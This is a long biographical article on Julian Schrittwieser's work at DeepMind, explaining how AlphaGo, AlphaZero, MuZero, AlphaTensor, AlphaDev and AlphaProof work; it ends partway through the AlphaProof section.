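# Julian Schrittwieser: his career from Google and DeepMind to Anthropic

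## Education, Google and the AlphaGo team, up to 2016

Julian Schrittwieser is an Austrian AI researcher and software engineer, and a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 after about ten years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He was on the team there that built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at the full game of Go without a handicap. His X profile also lists AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaProof and reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models among his earlier projects.

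### Vienna and Google

Schrittwieser comes from Lower Austria and studied at TU Wien (the Vienna University of Technology), according to SN.at's *Forscher und Tagespresse-Gründer unter "Forbes-30 unter 30"* (2018), which reported his place on Forbes's European 30 Under 30 list. His degree was a bachelor's in software engineering. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Julian Schrittwieser*, which relies on his LinkedIn profile, dates it to 2013.

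He was not planning to work on AI at the time. On Stack Overflow's *Podcast 317* (2021), he recalled that he got into computers as a child because he wanted to make games, first in BASIC and Visual Basic and then in C++. He always preferred building the engine, so he never finished a game. As a student he was more interested in computer security than in machine learning, and he went to hacker conferences such as the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany and DEF CON in the United States.

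After university he joined Google as a software engineer, though the year is slightly uncertain. SN.at gives 2012 but also says he joined after his studies, which is hard to reconcile with a degree from 2013. Schrittwieser named no year on the podcast, but he said he was about a year into the job when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which suggests he joined in 2013.

Schrittwieser described his move into AI as something of an accident. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, came to his office to give a talk about what the laboratory did differently. Schrittwieser had the day off but happened to check his email, saw that the talk would be about programs that learn to play Atari games, and reached the office just in time. The talk convinced him that he had to change teams. Because he had little background in AI, he transferred as a software engineer and did mostly engineering at first, while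 he worked through whatever papers, courses and books he could find. His account contradicts a forum member's note, quoted by Uberdude (2017) in the Go forum thread *AlphaGo Zero*, that his background was "naturally, in machine learning" and that Hassabis had won him over with a talk about AlphaGo.

When Schrittwieser left in 2024, he said he had been at DeepMind for ten years, so he transferred there in about 2014. Including the year before the transfer, he spent about eleven or twelve years at Google. He has also written that he used C++ at Google for ten years, which is evidently a round figure too.

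### Networks, rewards and search

The Atari programs combined two techniques that run through everything he has worked on since. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on data instead of writing by hand. Reinforcement learning, or RL, trains a system by trial and reward, so that choices that led to good results become more likely. On the podcast Schrittwieser put it in terms of an environment: the system acts, it may receive a reward at each step, and the aim is to make the sum of the rewards as large as possible. A self-driving car might earn a little for speed and lose a great deal for an accident. In an Atari game the reward is simply the score, and in Go it comes only at the end, as a win or a loss. (The large language models, or LLMs, that companies such as Anthropic build are also neural networks. They learn to predict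 text, and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks.)

Go was the obvious next target for a group with these tools. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that computers had mastered noughts and crosses in 1952, checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997. Go was harder partly because of its size. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, compared with about 10¹²³ in chess. No computer can search every sequence in either game, but chess programs could stop after some moves and judge the position with a formula. Researchers believed that nobody could write such a formula for Go.

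The best Go programs therefore relied on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible moves and explores the promising ones most. To judge a position, they played the game out from there many times with fast, crude moves and averaged the results of these playouts, called rollouts. Schrittwieser (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, a blog post for the day of publication, dated the arrival of MCTS in Go to about 2007 and noted that progress soon slowed again. The high point came in 2013, when the program Crazy Stone beat a professional after starting with four extra stones on the board.

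### How AlphaGo works

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks that supply two kinds of estimate. The policy is an estimate of how likely each possible move is to be the best, which narrows the tree by letting the search ignore most of the 250 moves. The value is an estimate of how well the game will turn out from the current position, so the search can judge a line of play without following it to the end of the game. Silver, Huang and colleagues built these parts in stages, which they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), the paper behind Schrittwieser's post.

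The AlphaGo team first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from human games on KGS, an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups. The team also trained a much simpler policy for the rollouts. It was right only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the large network took 3 milliseconds.

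Predicting a human move is not the same as winning, so the second stage used self-play, in which a program trains on games that it plays against itself. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game the team adjusted its numbers, ρ, according to the rule

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the move *a* in position *s*, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game became a little more likely, and every move in a lost game a little less. It is a blunt rule, because a good move in a lost game suffers too, but over very many games such errors average out. The new network beat the old one in more than 80% of their games. Without any search it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

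Training the value network was harder. When the team used complete human games, the network memorised their results. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one outcome, so they gave the network far less to learn from than their number suggested. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a separate game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. A single evaluation by this network was almost as accurate as rollouts with the full self-play policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

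The search brings the parts together. Each simulation starts at the present position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move with the largest value of

Q + bonus, where bonus ∝ P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of visits. An untried move with a probability of 0.4 thus starts with a bonus proportional to 0.4, and after three visits the bonus has fallen to 0.1. From then on the move has to earn its visits through Q. When the walk reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it twice, once with the value network (v) and once with a fast rollout to the end of the game (z), and blends the answers:

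V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

It then updates the averages and counts along the path and starts again. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo played best when it gave the value network and the rollouts equal weight (λ = 0.5). That version won at least 95% of games against the other variants, so the rollouts were still useful alongside the new value network. The first policy network, trained on human games, worked better in the search than the self-play policy, although the self-play policy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues supposed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had settled on a single favourite. In the finished program, self-play therefore contributed through the value network, and the policy network trained on human games still suggested which moves to search.

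### The matches

With five seconds per move, AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave the strongest of them a four-stone head start, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

In a formal match on 5–9 October 2015, the distributed version of AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and European champion three years running, by five games to none. DeepMind kept the result quiet until *Nature* published the paper in January 2016. Many in the field had thought such a win was at least ten years away.

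Fan Hui was far below the best players in the world, so AlphaGo's decisive test was its match in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan South Korean professional who had dominated the game for a decade. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing the fourth game. The program had changed somewhat since the *Nature* paper. According to the team's later description, reproduced by Uberdude, its networks were larger and had trained for longer, and it ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. Its value network had also learned from games played by the full program, including its search, and the team had repeated that cycle several times.

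The most famous moment of the match was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Early in the game, strong players put most of their stones on the third line from the edge, which secures territory, or on the fourth, which builds influence over the centre. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, which was usually thought to give the opponent too much. According to a book chapter published by Manning, Michael Redmond, a professional player who was commentating, took the stone back off the demonstration board and looked around as if to check that he had the right move. Lee thought for 12 minutes before he replied. About fifty moves later the fighting had reached that stone, which was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo.

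AlphaGo could play a move that hardly any professional would consider, even though its first suggestions came from human games, because its search formula uses the policy's probability mainly to steer the early simulations. A move with a low probability can still be chosen if the simulations that try it keep returning good results.

### Schrittwieser's part

The AlphaGo paper has twenty authors. David Silver and Aja Huang are listed first, as equal contributors, and Schrittwieser is seventh. A keynote biography on Maastricht University's site says he "authored" the paper at the age of 23, which fits his age but overstates his share. The order of names does not show who built which component. Schrittwieser recalls doing engineering work in the first years and spending more time on machine learning as he learned it. He can be seen playing ten seconds into the video that accompanied his blog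 post.

He has since written about the program from an engineer's point of view. Asked how low-level the code has to be to get the most out of the hardware, he answered that playing strength depends on balancing two aims. The program should keep its accelerators (GPUs or TPUs, the chips that run the networks) as busy as possible, because evaluating more positions gives better estimates, but it should also concentrate on the most promising line of play. These aims conflict because the chips work most efficiently on many positions at once, whereas a search would ideally have the result for one position before choosing the next.

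In the paper's results, a larger network evaluated positions more accurately but took longer on each, so the search covered fewer of them. More hardware brought a modest improvement. The distributed version, with 176 GPUs to the single machine's 8, won 77% of the games between them, a difference of slightly less than one amateur rank on the paper's scale. Choosing positions well mattered more. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov.

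Schrittwieser's standing on the team rose quickly after that. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero, lists him second of seventeen authors, after Silver, and marks him as one of three who contributed equally.

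## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, Schrittwieser and his colleagues built three successors to AlphaGo, each needing less human knowledge than the last. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules, which let it play Atari games as well. Schrittwieser is second author on the AlphaGo Zero paper, third on both AlphaZero papers and first on the MuZero paper.

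### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started with random network weights and learned everything from self-play, whereas AlphaGo got its first policy from human games. Silver and colleagues also dropped the rollouts, gave the network only the stones on the board instead of hand-made descriptions of the position, and merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs.

The most important change was in how the program learned from its own games. It now ran a tree search before every move in training, and used the result of the search as a lesson for the network:

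1. In each position the network gives a policy p and a value v, and a search of 1,600 simulations uses them to explore the possible moves.
2. The share of visits that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move from these. They are usually better than p, because the search has looked at where the moves lead.
3. At the end of the game, every position in it gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
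4. Training brings p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

Training makes this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the value. The second is smallest when the policy matches the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small, which makes it less likely to memorise its games. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search then gives it 60% of its visits, training pushes the probability towards 60%, whoever wins the game. This avoids a problem in AlphaGo's self-play training, which made a good move less likely if the game was lost.

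In a comment on Schrittwieser's blog post *MuZero Intuition* (2020), a reader pointed out that the loop looks circular, since the search depends on the network it is supposed to improve. Schrittwieser agreed that the network both guides the search and learns from it, but explained that a search combines many value estimates and so arrives at a better policy than the network's first guess. The final result of each game also comes from the rules of Go, not the network, which keeps the values tied to real wins and losses.

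After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Both programs had two hours per game, as in the Seoul match, but AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs and its opponent on 48. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days and matched it against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 under the same time limit. Master used the same algorithm and type of network but started from human data and hand-made features, so this match came closest to testing directly whether human knowledge still helped. In a smaller test, the team trained an identical network to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it at Go within 24 hours.

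AlphaGo Zero improved on AlphaGo partly because of its network design, not only because it dropped the human games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero still depended heavily on search. The final program had a rating of 5,185, but its network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, reached only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

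The paper's statement of contributions credits Schrittwieser with work on the learning algorithm, the search and the framework for evaluating the program. Silver is the only other person credited in all three areas. The statement does not credit Schrittwieser with managing the project or writing the paper.

### Questions on Reddit

David Silver and Schrittwieser answered questions about the work on Reddit in October 2017. One person argued that data now mattered more than the algorithm. Amateur programmers could copy the method from the paper, the person said, but they could not afford the training, whereas anyone could copy a trained network. Schrittwieser thought the algorithm was still more important. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had trained much more efficiently than AlphaGo, and he expected more large gains in how much a program could learn from the same data. This is a good argument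 about research progress, but it does not help amateurs who lack the hardware.

Another person asked how Go compared with StarCraft II, a strategy video game that DeepMind had just taken up. Schrittwieser answered that a StarCraft player has many more possible actions and much more to observe. He thought one of the largest differences was hidden information, because a "fog of war" covers much of the StarCraft map, while both Go players see the whole board.

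The most popular question was why the training had been so stable. Programs that learn from self-play often forget what they knew or get stuck in cycles, with each version beating only the one before. Silver credited the search, which improves the policy so much at each step that the network only has to copy the result. This seems much more stable than making many small adjustments based on wins and losses.

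Schrittwieser also told someone who hoped to work at a company like DeepMind not to be put off by not having a master's degree, since he didn't have one either. He had started playing Go only when he joined the project, and when someone asked about a famous move from 1846, he passed the question to Fan Hui.

### AlphaZero and the Stockfish matches

Chess was a deliberate choice for the next program. On the Stack Overflow podcast, Schrittwieser recalled that many people thought MCTS was fine for Go but would not do well in chess, where alpha-beta search had been very successful. Alpha-beta programs such as Stockfish examine tens of millions of positions per second and skip branches that cannot affect the result.

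*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero without the parts that relied on special features of Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero did not do this because it does not work in chess, where pawns only move forward. AlphaZero also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws. It updated a single network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero had switched to a new network only after the new one won 55% of its games against the old one.

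The team used almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the method was more general than the networks it produced. A network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It learned this quickly because 5,000 TPUs were generating its games; a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. The team published a first set of matches in December 2017 and a second a year later, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues).

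| Game and opponent | 2017: 100 games, one minute per move | 2018: three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% wins |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% wins |

The first chess match led to a dispute about whether the conditions had been fair to Stockfish. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move, so it could not save time for difficult positions. It had 64 processor threads but only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. It was the version that had won a 2016 championship, and it played without an opening book, a library of prepared first moves. The results had not been peer reviewed either. According to VentureBeat, the journal *Science* accepted the work only after months of revisions.

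The rematch dealt with most of these complaints. Stockfish had normal tournament time and 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. Silver and colleagues also ran matches against the newest version of Stockfish, from January 2018, and against a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won them all by a large margin. It also beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

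AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the rematch, counting a draw as half a win. The original conditions may therefore have favored AlphaZero somewhat, although longer games between strong programs also tend to produce more draws. It is hard to say whether the hardware was equal, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for them. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions, about 60,000 per second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

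Schrittwieser had a larger role in AlphaZero than in AlphaGo Zero. The *Science* paper lists thirteen authors and marks him, Silver and Thomas Hubert as equal contributors. Its statement of contributions lists him under algorithm design, programming, experiments and project management. Hubert is the only other person listed under all four.

### How MuZero works

AlphaZero no longer needed human games, but it still needed the rules. Its search used them to work out the position after each simulated move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser explained on the podcast that this requirement excludes most practical problems, because nobody can write an exact simulator for everything that might happen around a robot or a car.

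Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model, which is the network's own prediction of what follows from an action. It has three parts:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns what the program has observed so far into a block of numbers called the hidden state. In Go it receives the last eight board positions, and in Atari the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them.
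- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), gives the policy and the value for a hidden state.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once to the real position and then g three times, once for each imagined move. It uses f to evaluate the hidden states along the way. It never has to reconstruct the board or the screen, and its training does not require the hidden state to resemble either. Earlier learned models were often built to predict every pixel, which took a great deal of computation, much of it spent on irrelevant details. Silver told Fortune (2020) that the team was in effect telling the system to "make up your own internal fiction about how the world works", as long as that fiction led to decisions that worked in reality.

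The training compares this fiction with what really happened. MuZero takes a position from a stored game, computes its hidden state, and then feeds in the next five actions that the player actually took. At each step it makes three predictions, and each has its own loss:

- Reward: the difference between the predicted reward and the one the game gave.
- Value: the difference between the predicted value and how things turned out. In board games this is the final result. In Atari it is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what would follow.
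- Policy: the difference between the predicted policy and the share of visits that each action received in the search.

MuZero adds up the three losses over all the steps and adjusts h, g and f together. The dynamics function therefore learns whatever helps to predict rewards, values and good moves, and need not model anything else.

MuZero plays without being given the full rules, but it does receive some information about them. It is given the reward, as Schrittwieser said on the podcast, and the list of legal moves in the real position, though not in the hypothetical positions in its search. In chess, the team also used its knowledge of the rules when it gave MuZero the last 100 board positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

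### A search choice step by step

MuZero's search follows the move with the highest score, as AlphaGo's did, but it weights the policy a little differently. In a footnote to *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser gave a simplified version of the weight on the policy, which makes the score

score = value + 1.25 × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to the move) × policy

Suppose a position has had 49 visits in all, the square root of which is 7. The first move has a value of 0.50, a policy of 0.6 and 40 visits. The second has a value of 0.62, a policy of 0.1 and 9 visits.

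First move: 0.50 + 1.25 × 7 ÷ 41 × 0.6 = 0.63

Second move: 0.62 + 1.25 × 7 ÷ 10 × 0.1 = 0.71

The search explores the second move next, although the network gave it a six times lower probability of being the best. The first move's bonus has shrunk to 0.13, so the values now matter more. If the search ended here, MuZero would still play the first move in a match because it has more visits. The square root makes an unexplored move's bonus grow slowly as the search continues, so the search may return to that move later.

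The full formula adds a logarithmic term to the 1.25. Even after 800 visits that term is only about 0.04, so the short version is accurate enough for most purposes.

For Atari, the program must add the immediate reward to the value of an action and rescale the total to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree. Without the rescaling, the policy would have almost no influence in a game with very large scores. Schrittwieser noted in the comments that the maximum score is 21 in Pong but over a million in Atlantis.

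### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games, the same as AlphaZero. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, with a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained its learned model with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but with up to 10 seconds it still did as well as AlphaZero did with the real rules. DeepMind's later summary, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), reported that going from 0.1 to 50 seconds per move added more than 1,000 Elo points in Go, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional.

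The team trained MuZero separately on each of the 57 games in the standard Atari set and allowed 50 simulations per search. On the usual scale, random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%, compared with 1,921% and 4,025% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which did not plan ahead. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

Planning helped less in Atari than in Go. After training, MuZero's scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations, and it played well with just one, which amounts to following the policy without looking ahead. Search helped more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks trained with more simulations learned faster and played better. When the team replaced MuZero's search-based training with R2D2's method, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

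MuZero also failed completely at some games, which the averages do not show. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, published in December 2020, gives the score for every game. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. Montezuma's Revenge gives no points until the player has made a long series of correct moves. A program that learns from rewards can easily fail to find the first one, and better search does not help if it has no rewards to learn from.

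### Reanalyse and the need for data

MuZero needed 20 billion frames of each Atari game to reach these scores, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. A robot could not practise for that long, so the need for this much data was a serious obstacle to the practical uses Schrittwieser had in mind.

The team addressed this with Reanalyse, which lets the program learn more from games it has already played. The observations, actions and rewards in a stored game are fixed, but the search results saved with them come from an older, weaker network. Reanalyse searches the same positions again with the latest network, which produces better policy and value targets. The program can repeat this each time the network improves. In the 2019 paper, these fresh targets were used for 80% of the policy updates, while DeepMind's summary gives the share of reanalysed data as 90%.

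With Reanalyse, MuZero reached a median of 731% from 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. The best earlier result from that much data was 431%. Reanalyse may not explain the whole gain, because the team also changed other settings and used each stored position twenty times as often in training. The result was far below the 2,041% that MuZero reached with a hundred times as much data, but it was the kind of progress in data efficiency that Schrittwieser had predicted on Reddit two years earlier.

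Schrittwieser is the first of the paper's twelve authors and shares equal credit with Ioannis Antonoglou, Hubert and Silver. According to the contribution statement in *Nature*, these four designed the algorithm and, with help from others, wrote the paper. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou, Hubert and Simon Schmitt wrote the program and ran the experiments. DeepMind's patent application names Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and Hubert as the inventors. Although Schrittwieser is first author, Fortune described Silver as the team's leader.

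MuZero's learned model predicted a single outcome for each action, and the team left environments with chance events for later work. The paper did not deal with hidden information either, which Schrittwieser had named as a major difficulty in StarCraft. Silver told Fortune that MuZero might be able to learn games such as poker and bridge, but DeepMind had not yet tried.

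## From games to code, algorithms and proofs, 2021 to 2024

From 2021, Schrittwieser and his colleagues applied the methods behind AlphaZero and MuZero to practical and mathematical problems by treating them as games. This approach can work when a program builds its answer step by step and a computer can score the result. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) presents several of these projects as one effort to move from games to computer systems. Schrittwieser was first author of one paper in this period and one of many contributors to the larger projects.

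### MuZero beyond games

MuZero's first practical use was compressing YouTube videos. An encoder has to decide how finely to store each frame, and the more data it uses on one frame, the less it has for the others. Early choices therefore affect later ones, as in a game, but there is no opponent, and some videos are much harder to compress than others. The team scored each attempt as a win or a loss against MuZero's own earlier results. With the VP9 video format, MuZero made files 6.28% smaller on average at the same quality.

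Schrittwieser's first-author paper, *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), extended Reanalyse, MuZero's method of learning more from stored games. The new version, MuZero Unplugged, could learn entirely from recorded play. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, is useful where trial and error would be slow or dangerous. MuZero Unplugged beat earlier methods on RL Unplugged, a standard collection of recorded Atari games and simulated control tasks. It used the same algorithm whether or not it could gather new data, while earlier approaches had needed special adjustments for recorded data.

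He also co-wrote a 2021 paper on Sampled MuZero, an algorithm for problems with too many possible actions to list. Its search considers only a sample of actions proposed by the network. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof both rely on this idea.

### AlphaCode

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, wrote programs for competitive programming problems. It used a language model, not tree search, to generate a very large number of candidate programs. It then ran them on the example tests in the problem, discarded those that failed and submitted a small selection of the rest. In contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, its average ranking was within the top 54.3%, about the level of a typical participant.

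A program can pass all the example tests and still fail on other inputs. On X, Schrittwieser shared DeepMind's announcement, which lists him fifth among the contributors.

### AlphaTensor

AlphaTensor looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation. To multiply two 2×2 matrices, with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄ numbered row by row, the usual method is

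c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃  
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄  
c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃  
c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)  
m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁  
m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)  
m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)  
m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄  
m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)  
m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The four results are then sums and differences of these products. For example, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, because the two a₁b₄ terms cancel and leave a₁b₂ + a₂b₄. The others are c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆.

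Strassen's method needs more additions, but as Schrittwieser explained in his blog post *Discovering Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022), additions take less computation than multiplications. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 matrices, so using the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For a 1,024×1,024 matrix, ten rounds of splitting reduce the number of multiplications to about a quarter.

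In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. They represented the multiplication task as a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers. For 2×2 matrices, the block has 4 × 4 × 4 cells, one for every combination of an entry a from the first matrix, an entry b from the second and an entry c from their product. A cell contains 1 if a times b is one of the terms added to get c, and 0 otherwise, so the block starts with eight 1s.

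In each move the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ from every cell (i, j, k). The player wins when every cell is 0. Each move stands for one multiplication, in which u gives a combination of the a's, v gives a combination of the b's, and w gives the results that their product contributes to. A win in seven moves is therefore a correct algorithm with seven multiplications.

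The usual method removes a single 1 per move and needs eight moves. Strassen's m₃ corresponds to u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1), because a₁(b₂ − b₄) contributes to both c₂ and c₄. Starting with this move clears one cell but makes three others non-zero, and later moves have to clear those. A player who always removed as much as possible would not choose it, so looking ahead is useful.

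AlphaTensor received −1 for every move, plus a penalty if it ran out of moves before emptying the block. Like AlphaZero, it used a network with a policy and a value to guide MCTS, but Fawzi and colleagues had to change several things:

- Most of the interesting cases had more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go, so the network sampled moves instead of rating them all.
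- Breaking a tensor into a few pieces is very hard, but building one from known pieces is easy. The team made 5 million such examples and trained the network on them alongside its own games. This worked much better than either kind of training alone.
- The value was deliberately optimistic. The network predicted a range of possible outcomes, and the search used the average of the top quarter, since only the best game mattered.

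AlphaTensor's best-known result was an algorithm for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so it does not help with the ordinary numbers in neural networks. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only equalled Strassen's 49 for 4×4 matrices, but it improved on the best known algorithms for some other sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

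Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of the University of Linz beat one of its records, reducing the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, found an algorithm for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which include the real numbers, that uses 48 multiplications. Strassen's method and AlphaTensor had needed 49. The new algorithm does not replace the one with 47 multiplications for arithmetic modulo 2, because it involves dividing by 2, which is impossible in that arithmetic. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write Python programs and then evolves them to find better solutions. AlphaTensor had instead found its algorithms by playing a game.

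Fewer multiplications do not always mean a faster program, so the team also rewarded AlphaTensor for its measured speed on a particular chip. The resulting algorithms beat Strassen's on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU, but an algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Schrittwieser stressed this practical side in his post. He is the ninth of the paper's thirteen authors.

### AlphaDev

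AlphaDev used a similar approach to improve short computer programs. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), it built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, with rewards for correct output and speed. It found a way to sort three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18. One step of the standard routine finds the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. AlphaDev's version leaves out the unnecessary comparison.

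These routines are now in a widely used C++ library, where larger sorting programs call them repeatedly. They made sorting up to 70% faster for sequences of five elements, but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000. Reinforcement learning was not always necessary. When the team gave a random search method a nearly optimal program to start from, it matched AlphaDev on the simplest routines with less computation. AlphaDev did better on routines that handle sequences of different lengths. Schrittwieser is 25th of the paper's 30 authors.

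### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof proves mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A language model can write a convincing proof with a mistake that people may take a long time to find. Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, so it can give AlphaProof reliable feedback, as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero.

In Lean, a proof starts from a goal and changes it with commands called tactics. Suppose the goal is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The first tactic assumes that P and Q are true. The second splits the remaining goal into two, one for Q and one for P, and one more tactic proves each from the assumption. Lean accepts the proof only when no goals are left.

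*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof searches for such proofs. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals, proposes tactics as text (the policy) and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs (the value). Lean runs the proposed tactics, and a tree search explores the resulting goals.

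The search differs from the one for Go because a proof must settle every part of a split goal, while a player needs only one good move. AlphaProof therefore works first on the part that looks hardest and measures a proof by its longest branch. The example above uses four tactics, but its longest branch has three, so the correct value at the start is −3. This measure favors proofs that divide the problem into parts of similar difficulty. Because no opponent is waiting for a move, AlphaProof can also keep a single tree for the whole attempt and return to any earlier step.

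AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. It began reinforcement learning only after this training, whereas AlphaZero had started from random play.

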